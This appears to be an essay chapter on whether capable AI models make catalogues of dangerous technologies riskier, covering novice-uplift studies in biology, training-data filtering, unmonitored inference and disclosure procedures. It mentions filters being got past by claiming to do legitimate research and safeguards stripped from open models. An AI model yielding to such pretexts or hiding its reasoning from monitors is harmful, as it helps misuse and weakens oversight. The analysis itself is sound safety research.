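Models are clearly good at retrieval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research by experts from many countries, accepts that much of the relevant information is already on the internet, but concludes that novices can find and apply it faster with a model. Models can also supply some of the practical knowledge that people usually gain at a laboratory bench, the kind Frank had thought stolen bomb blueprints would fail to convey. In one test, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. But the test used written questions, and a person who knows why an experiment failed may still lack the skill to repeat it properly.

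Researchers were combining published findings into new hypotheses before language models existed. In 1986 Don Swanson noticed that some papers connected fish oil with the thickness of blood, while others connected the thickness of blood with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. Nobody had published a direct link between fish oil and the disorder, so Swanson proposed one. King (2026) explains in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that such ideas can go unnoticed because no human can read all the relevant papers. A model can search far more of them, but combining their findings produces a hypothesis that someone still has to test.

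The best-known evidence on inference comes from *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether a model could work out a fact not stated in its training data. The researchers gave five famous cities meaningless labels, such as "City 50337", and trained GPT-3.5, an early chat model, on 25,225 statements about where those cities lay in relation to others. One distance places a hidden city on a circle around a known city, a second usually narrows its location to two points, and a third shows which point is right. The researchers left out known cities within 2,000 kilometres of each hidden city and made the distances slightly inaccurate, so that the model could not simply match them to figures it had memorised.

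No training statement said that City 50337 was Paris, but the model named the right city, its country or a local food more often than chance would predict, without writing out any reasoning. In other tasks, models worked out how biased a coin was from the results of single tosses, or defined a mathematical function from examples of its inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in every task on which the researchers compared them. But the results were unreliable, and GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions.

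Newer models may infer much more than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a related ability, in which models use facts from earlier training to explain examples they meet later. But the city experiment was easier than recovering a dangerous secret would be. The model had already learned about Paris and only had to connect it with a label. It also had about 5,000 statements for each city, all of them relevant. Someone trying to recover an unpublished fact about a weapon might have only a few vague clues, some of them wrong.

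Developers worry about this hidden kind of inference because it leaves no written trace they can monitor. For a catalogue, the more important case may be the ordinary one, where a model with web access reads the papers an entry alludes to, reasons about them in writing and explains the result to whoever asked.

Models have also begun to propose new ideas and designs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI research systems have reached findings that scientists had made but not yet published. A model trained on biological data has generated a substantially altered virus, though it infects bacteria, not people. In an earlier demonstration, researchers made trivial changes to a tool for reducing the toxicity of molecules so that it increased toxicity instead. Many AI-generated designs fail, however, and only physical tests can show which ones work.

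### What novices did with the models

Tests of a model alone cannot show what a person could do with it. Researchers therefore measure uplift, which is how much better people perform with the model than with a stated baseline, such as ordinary internet access.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared work done with and without AI models by 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task, either with models or without. The study used eight sets of computer-based tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

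Access to models raised novices' overall accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. The study's headline figure, that novices were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. From a 5% baseline, that ratio corresponds to an accuracy of about 18%, and its 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87 corresponds to about 12% to 27%.

On a virology troubleshooting test, novices with AI models averaged 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models. On a molecular biology test, experts outscored the assisted novices, 32.5% to 25.3%. Models working alone scored 49.2% on that test, so the novices got much less from the models than the models could provide.

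Models gave no measurable advantage in one long virology task, where people scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Every participant in that task had been given the most important published paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left them mainly with reading to do rather than searching. If so, the models may have helped in other tasks largely by finding the right source, which a catalogue's references could also do. The evidence for this is weak, because participants accidentally received incomplete instructions and models refused some requests.

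The novices were also overconfident. When they reported complete confidence, they were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without. Someone who is wrong more than half the time when certain would struggle with a long project, unless they noticed each mistake early enough to correct it.

All of this work took place on computers, and Zhang and colleagues call the effect in real laboratories an urgent open question. A laboratory trial from the same month, *Measuring mid-2025 LLM-assistance on novice performance in biology*, appears in the references of *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Judging by its title, the trial also tested models from mid-2025. Developers have since released much stronger ones, so neither study can show what a novice could do in a laboratory today.

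Earlier studies usually found small effects or none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that those studies had few and possibly unrepresentative participants, and that they soon became outdated. It also cites a more recent trial in which models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stand in for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon. The trend is towards greater uplift, but the studies differ too much in their tasks and participants to measure how fast uplift is growing.

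### Can developers take the knowledge out?

Developers could try to prevent misuse by removing hazardous text from a model's training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends research on filters that developers could share. It also calls for hard-to-reverse methods of removing dangerous knowledge from openly released models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists excluding pathogen data among current safeguards, but warns that many safeguards have not been thoroughly tested.

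Filtering should work best against retrieval, since a model cannot repeat text it has never processed. But a filter that removes only exact copies would still miss a great deal. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* reports that researchers led by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye found that models can piece together and memorise text from similar but not identical passages. The research concerned personal data, but the same could happen with laboratory methods, which people also describe in many slightly different ways.

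Filtering training data protects less against a model joining public fragments, because a model that can search the web may find pages its developer removed, and a user can paste in a paper directly. The participants in the novice study had a research tool with internet access, so a gap in a model's training would not necessarily have stopped them. The developer would also have to control what the model reads later, which is impossible once other people are running their own copies.

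Treutlein and colleagues were concerned that a model could infer dangerous facts its developer had tried to remove. A developer might remove every explicit statement of such a fact but leave ordinary laboratory protocols that hint at it. Removing the protocols too would make the model less useful to the scientists who rely on them. The city experiment gives a reason to doubt that filtering only explicit statements is enough, but it does not show how often a model could recover a fact its developer had removed completely.

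A filter also needs a description of what to remove, so developers who share one are sharing a small catalogue of hazards, which could leak like any other restricted list. Even without a leak, an attacker might learn something by looking for subjects that a model knows oddly little about compared with neighbouring ones. Flerov made a similar inference from the gap in the physics journals. A broad filter would make the gap harder to interpret, but would also remove more useful biology.

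### Two opposite effects on a catalogue

A capable AI model makes withholding details less useful, because a reader may be able to get them anyway, and this seems to favour publishing more. But it can also make naming a danger publicly more dangerous, because the name may be all that a reader lacks.

A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose an attacker needs an idea for a weapon and the technical details behind it. Without AI, he has a 10% chance of thinking of the idea and, once he has it, a 10% chance of finding the details. A model that is good at finding details raises his chance of finding them to 80%. If the model can also suggest dangers, his chance of getting the idea rises to 60%. These numbers are invented, and the table shows only his chance of getting the information, not of building a weapon.

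| AI available to the attacker | Nothing published | Name published, details withheld | Everything published |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Finds details | 8% | 80% | 100% |
| Finds details and suggests dangers | 48% | 80% | 100% |

Withholding the details keeps the attacker's chance down to 10% without AI, but only reduces it from 100% to 80% with a model that finds them.

Publishing the name of a danger raises the attacker's chance of success by nine percentage points when there is no AI, by 72 when a model can find the details, and by 32 when a model can also suggest the danger. Naming a danger is therefore riskiest when models are good at finding details but poor at suggesting the danger.

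Current models may well be in that position. The evidence that they can retrieve information is much better than the evidence that they can pick out a feasible new weapon without a hint. The people in the novice study also began with questions somebody else had written, much like a person who has just read a catalogue entry. But nobody has published a comparison of how well models do with and without such a hint for real dangers, and publishing one would itself be hazardous.

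The table leaves out defenders, who also learn from publication. As in the earlier model of availability, a warning may still be worth the risk of publishing if defenders can do enough with it. AI raises the amount of protection a warning must provide to justify that risk, at least until models can suggest the danger unprompted. After that, withholding the warning provides less protection, and the case for publishing it improves.

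A compiler could test a draft entry by giving it to several models and seeing how much of the withheld material they supply. The strongest models usually run on their developers' servers, so the test would reveal the entry to those companies. A good result would also go out of date, because models released in two years may easily complete an entry that today's models cannot, and by then the compiler cannot take it back.

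### Defenders have the same models

AI can help people find dangers as well as create them. The case against mirror bacteria depended on specialists from several fields, and a model that draws on all those fields might propose a link between their findings sooner. Specialists would still have to check the link, but they would know whom to consult.

Long lists of possible dangers will probably become easy to produce. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that as the cost of generating hypotheses approaches zero, science will depend increasingly on scarce money and laboratory time for testing them. For example, computers can now predict millions of new crystal structures, but researchers still have to make the crystals to confirm the predictions.

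Someone using a good model to compile a catalogue might have thousands of plausible entries and no way to check most of them. Software maintainers already have a similar problem with flaws that AI reports, but they can run the program to see whether a flaw is real. Building a weapon to see whether it works would be dangerous and usually illegal. Defenders will have to rely on partial tests and expert judgement, and could miss real hazards among the false entries.

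The testing bottleneck also slows attackers. An attacker needs only one idea that works, but has to find it among many that don't, and each failure uses up time and materials. Al-Qaeda got little for its money even when it pursued a type of weapon that states had already built. This favours defenders, provided they do not publish a ranking that would help attackers find the ideas that work.

If attackers and defenders ask the same models for dangerous ideas, they may get similar answers. Tomašev and colleagues list a lack of intellectual variety among the current limitations of AI scientists. Someone compiling a catalogue could therefore check whether several models readily suggest a proposed entry. If they do, attackers can probably get the idea too, and leaving it out of the catalogue will give less protection. If they don't, that is only weak evidence that the idea is obscure, because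 the models may have refused to answer or the compiler may have asked badly.

AI may help defenders most in work that doesn't require a list of dangerous technologies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers using AI to detect pathogens and develop vaccines and drugs "likely a key mitigation strategy". Better detection could protect people from a disease that no one compiling a list had thought of, and researchers can improve detection without telling attackers which disease to make.

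### Materials, hands and refusals

An AI model in 1964 might have shortened the Livermore physicists' three years of design work, but it would have done little about the plants needed to make plutonium.

Biology needs less equipment, but novices would still have to buy it, obtain controlled materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand. Some experts think these barriers remain substantial. Companies that screen DNA orders add another barrier, which works no matter how a customer learned what to order. These barriers are weaker against trained biologists, who already have the skills and may work in a laboratory that has the materials. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts still disagree about whether AI mainly helps such people work faster or lets novices attempt things they could not do before.

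Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some questions and answers. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra precautions against biological or chemical misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic did so without definitive proof that their models were dangerous enough to need these precautions. Anthropic, for example, said it could not rule out that further testing would show its model had reached the danger threshold.

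These safeguards are imperfect. For example, researchers have got past filters by claiming to be doing legitimate research. In the novice study, 89.6% of participants with access to models did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Participants who did not mention a difficulty may never have encountered a safeguard, because they were answering test questions about biology rather than asking for help with an attack. Some also had experience testing AI models, which most terrorists presumably lack.

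Zhang and colleagues also suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter misuse better than refusals. A refusal shows a user that he has asked about something sensitive, so he may look elsewhere, whereas a wrong answer could waste months of his time. But an honest scientist who received the same answer might also waste months or have an accident, so developers would have to be very sure that a user was malicious before misleading him.

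Specialised biological AI tools have fewer safeguards than chatbots. One survey of 375 such tools found that only 3% had any. In another, 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those (about 14% of the best-performing tools) were fully open source. Users can also remove many safeguards from openly released models, so someone compiling a catalogue should not count on models' refusals to protect a detail left out of it.

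### The evidence is hazardous too

Measuring how much AI helps with real weapons raises information hazards. A study that asked volunteers to work on a real weapon could be dangerous and might break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore often substitute harmless tasks, such as making a medicine or growing safe bacteria. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that this restriction and the classification of relevant data make the size of the risk harder to judge.

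A substitute task may overstate the danger if it leaves out the hardest step of making a weapon, or understate it if it tests only one model at a time, since an attacker could combine several tools. According to the report, it is unclear whether current evaluations underestimate or overestimate the danger.

The report's previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), noted that governments and others keep important findings confidential to prevent misuse, including findings about malicious actors and the technical problems that hold them back. A compiler needs those findings to judge whether a catalogue entry is feasible. Without them, the compiler may publish a danger that officials know is close to feasible, or withhold one that they know is impractical.

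Researchers who publish have to defend the decision. Zhang and colleagues describe their study of novices as an attention hazard, because it tells people with little training that AI could help them perform like experts. They published overall results without instructions that could help someone cause harm, and argued that concealing the finding would leave governments unprepared.

Their precaution covers details, but readers can also learn from the overall results. An attacker who reads that models fail at a particular step learns where he needs a human expert. If he reads that they succeed, he learns which tool to use.

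## Who should decide what a public catalogue contains?

Every entry in a catalogue requires three decisions: whether to search for the danger, whether to record any findings, and whom to tell. People often argue about these as if they were one decision, even though a different person may control each. For example, a funder can refuse to pay for a search but has little power over a scientist who has already found something.

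### Searching and recording

One argument for searching comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a few household materials. Nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make, which he puts down to luck.

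Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

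If the hypothesis is true, an early search could be very valuable, because Bostrom's main remedies, far stronger policing and global governance, would take many years to build, and a black ball might give only days of warning. But a search whose results nobody will use adds danger without protection, since, as Bostrom also points out, assessing a risk reduces it only if somebody then acts on the assessment.

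A sceptical blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, replies that nobody has produced a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or hacking. It also raises the concern that reasoning from extreme cases leads to bad policy. This is a stronger objection to mass surveillance than to a modest search, which would do far less harm if the hypothesis is false.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who takes the hypothesis seriously, gives a better reason to hesitate in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). He imagines a planet with no natural fires, where the sand is made of a metal that would burn across the whole surface once lit. The inhabitants would find the idea of such a fire absurd until they understood the chemistry, and after that anyone could start one. On that planet, researching the catalogue entry would remove the main barrier to the catastrophe.

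Nielsen admits he is tempted to prove that such "recipes for ruin" exist, and thinks scientists should resist the temptation. The people best able to search for these recipes may therefore be poor judges of whether to start. A search is easier to justify when well-meaning researchers are already working towards a dangerous technology, as they were with mirror bacteria, because staying ignorant of the danger will not protect anyone for long.

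Writing down a danger lets other people check it, but the record can leak. Even a partial record can be enough for a reader to work out the rest. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that there was a very simple way to make a crude bomb, but deliberately left out much of the explanation. Nielsen reports that a physicist who read the interview then worked out a design, though he would still have needed plutonium. A compiler can sometimes avoid the problem by recording only the missing defence, such as better detection of outbreaks, and leaving out the weapon that suggested it.

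### Ten people who can each publish

Suppose ten people know of a danger that would be better kept quiet, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. If they all rely on the same misleading paper, so that either all of them make the mistake or none do, the chance that anyone publishes is only 10%.

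Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can arise without selfishness or a general bias towards publishing. In their model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, and the most optimistic person decides for everyone. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16% chance of thinking the action worthwhile. With four people, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about half.

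The horsepox synthesis looks like an example of the unilateralist's curse. The Canadian team that built the virus and published its method in 2018 hoped for a safer smallpox vaccine, but critics feared the method would also help someone make smallpox. Other laboratories had the skills, but only one team had to decide that the work was a good idea. The curse can also affect journals, because a rejected author can try another one. Two journals turned down the horsepox paper before *PLOS ONE* accepted it.

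Whether the unilateralist's curse explains the case depends on why no other laboratory had made horsepox. If several had considered it and held back for fear of misuse, the Canadian team went ahead with work that most had privately decided against. If the others simply saw no reason to spend the money, they had never judged the danger. Nobody has surveyed them, so the case illustrates how the curse could happen but is weaker evidence that it did.

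Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could each act alone become less willing to do so. They can share their reasoning, defer to the group, or adjust their own judgement without talking to anyone. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if the apparent benefit exceeds one standard deviation of the error in their estimate, while for two people the threshold is 0.54 standard deviations. A virologist could apply the idea by asking whether an experiment would still seem worth doing if every other laboratory had considered it and refused.

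Talking to others is usually better than guessing what they think, but it may require disclosing the information in dispute. Bostrom describes this as Szilard's dilemma. Szilard's colleagues would not stop publishing unless he explained why they should, and each explanation spread the idea.

### When the cautious person decides

Deferring to the group can also suppress a warning that people need. If ten people must all approve a useful warning, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one blocks it is again about 65%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and cite UN Security Council vetoes as an example.

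Microsoft and the DNA company Twist Bioscience prepared a report on a pilot project. James Diggans of Twist said the reviewers' opinions varied widely with their tolerance for risk, according to the National Academies. Because the authors kept removing information until every reviewer was satisfied, the most cautious reviewers could have an outsized influence.

In theory, majority voting does much better than either extreme. If six of the ten had to approve publication and their errors were independent, they would publish wrongly only about once in 7,000 times. But people in one field share training, funders and assumptions, so their errors are rarely independent. The 2019 meeting favoured making mirror bacteria, and a vote there might well have rejected the warning that a different group published five years later.

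*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. A blog post, *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), adds that people may already conform enough by instinct, in which case a deliberate rule would make them too cautious. These objections are good reasons not to give any one colleague a veto, but weaker reasons to let someone publish alone, because publication cannot be undone. A lone dissenter could instead have the right to demand a fresh review.

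### RAND's forms and scores

RAND's biosecurity centre has written a procedure for deciding what to do with its own hazardous findings. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, which had not been peer reviewed when they posted it. It has three stages:

- Before submitting a proposal, the lead researcher fills in a ten-question form about possible hazards and benefits. This usually takes under half an hour, and a researcher who expects no hazard can stop after the first question.
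- Within eight weeks of starting, and no later than the project's midpoint, the team answers 16 more detailed questions.
- At the end, before publication, the team repeats both forms to catch hazards that nobody expected.

In the second form, researchers score four questions about likelihood from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain) and four about consequences from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They average each set, convert the averages into two final scores and look up the result in a five-by-five matrix.

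| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Proceed, but share results only with people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

A project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences, for example, is in the intermediate group. The centre's leaders start with the matrix, but they also weigh the benefits and the researchers' written answers before making the final decision. For difficult cases, they can convene a review board of inside and outside experts, which advises but cannot overrule them.

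The procedure starts before the research does, so it covers the decision to search, which journal editors see too late. However, it also creates a record almost by default, because researchers have to describe the dangerous information, who might exploit it and how bad the harm could be. Atanda and colleagues also suggest that institutions keep logs of the projects they assess. After a few years, the completed forms would themselves be a catalogue, so they would need protection too.

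### A ladder with names on it

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a procedure for AI safety research that a compiler could adapt. Its disclosure ladder has four levels:

- publish everything the law allows
- publish with dangerous details removed, and log the reason
- give sensitive material to vetted outsiders
- delay release, but announce now that the material exists and why it is being held back

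A committee that includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected to the study and at least one outside expert decides each restriction. Its members sign a five-part form covering who could misuse the material and how, how likely and harmful that would be, what precautions are feasible, which restriction level applies, and when or under what conditions they will reconsider. A public log then lists the level, the review date, the kind of material withheld and the committee members' names. Anyone can challenge the decision before a second committee, at least half of whose members must be new.

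Navaie puts the burden on people who want secrecy, since an incomplete form is a reason to refuse the restriction. This discourages researchers from using vague dangers as an excuse to hide their work. It fits less well with Lewis and colleagues' advice that uncertainty usually favours caution, because a committee may leave out the estimate of harm when nobody knows how bad the danger is, and that omission would then count against the restriction.

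### The sleeping bell

Suppose a compiler learns that a bell of a certain shape would put everyone who heard it to sleep for three days. Nobody has cast one. Legends about such bells are common, but only the compiler and two colleagues know the shape, and good earplugs would protect people.

Under Navaie's procedure, the committee might complete its form like this:

1. **Misuse:** A robber could order the bell from any foundry and use it on a small town.
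2. **Likelihood and harm:** If the shape became public, somebody would probably cast the bell within a year. Some sleepers would die.
3. **Precautions:** The entry can warn people and recommend earplugs without giving the shape. Foundries can watch for unusual orders.
4. **Level:** The warning is public, and two acoustics laboratories receive the shape so that they can test earplugs.
5. **Review:** The committee will reconsider in two years, or sooner if towns have enough earplugs.

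The log would then show that the committee had withheld an object's dimensions and list the committee's members. This is a sensible result, although a robber could learn from the log that the dimensions matter and whom he might bribe.

If there were no legends and nobody else had imagined that a bell could do this, the name would be an idea hazard. But even at the most restrictive level of the ladder, the committee announces that the material exists and explains why it is withholding it. The committee could log only "one entry withheld", but then outsiders would have almost nothing to challenge.

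### Guesses, interests and absent countries

Neither procedure makes the estimates reliable. RAND's likelihood scale comes from a US intelligence directive, but Atanda and colleagues merged the directive's two lowest ranges, so a score of 1 covers likelihoods up to 20%. A weapon that would kill a million people gets that score whether its chance of use is 0.01% or 20%, although the expected deaths are 100 in the first case and 200,000 in the second. The team acknowledges the problem and advises calculating expected harm directly for unlikely but severe events. Most entries in a catalogue of unbuilt weapons would probably be of that kind, so its compilers could rarely rely on the matrix.

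The consequence score is also weak because it draws on questions, such as those about preventing and detecting misuse, that Atanda and colleagues accept may be beyond the researchers' expertise. They allow "I don't know" as an answer and expect the centre's leaders to look more closely. Navaie's committee has no fixed scale, so it could record a range, such as 0.1% to 5%, which would at least show how uncertain it was.

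Both procedures also give a vote or the final word to someone with an interest in the outcome. RAND's leaders need publications and funding, and a frightening finding may bring both. In Navaie's procedure, the lead researcher sits on the committee that judges the research. The ladder also covers commercial secrets, so a company might describe a trade secret as a hazard. Naming the committee's members gives them a reason to be careful, but a compiler would do better to let the researcher give evidence and then leave before the committee deliberates.

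RAND's procedure does not allow outside appeals. Navaie's does, but an outsider who cannot read the entry will struggle to show that the committee exaggerated the threat. A standing reviewer from another institution, with access to every restricted entry, could argue the outsider's case, but would also be one more person who might leak an entry.

A good procedure in one institution also does little to stop others from publishing. If ten institutions each have a committee with a 10% chance of wrongly approving publication, the chance that at least one publishes is 65%. If each committee erred only 2% of the time, that chance would fall to about 18%. To reduce it further, the institutions would have to consult each other before publishing, as Szilard's friends tried to do in 1939.

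Even if everyone able to publish a catalogue agreed, their decision could leave out the people most at risk. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty technologically advanced countries, each able to cool the planet alone. Under the principle of conformity, each of the twenty would consider the others' judgement, but the rest of the world would not count as part of the group because it could not act. Similarly, a committee in California or London could publish a danger that its own country's hospitals would contain, while countries with few laboratories or vaccines suffered most of the deaths. It could also withhold a warning that those countries needed.

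Neither procedure reserves a place for such countries. Inviting all of them to read every entry would make leaks far more likely, but they could help write the rules without reading any entries. They could decide, for example, how long a committee may withhold a warning from a health ministry whose population is at risk.
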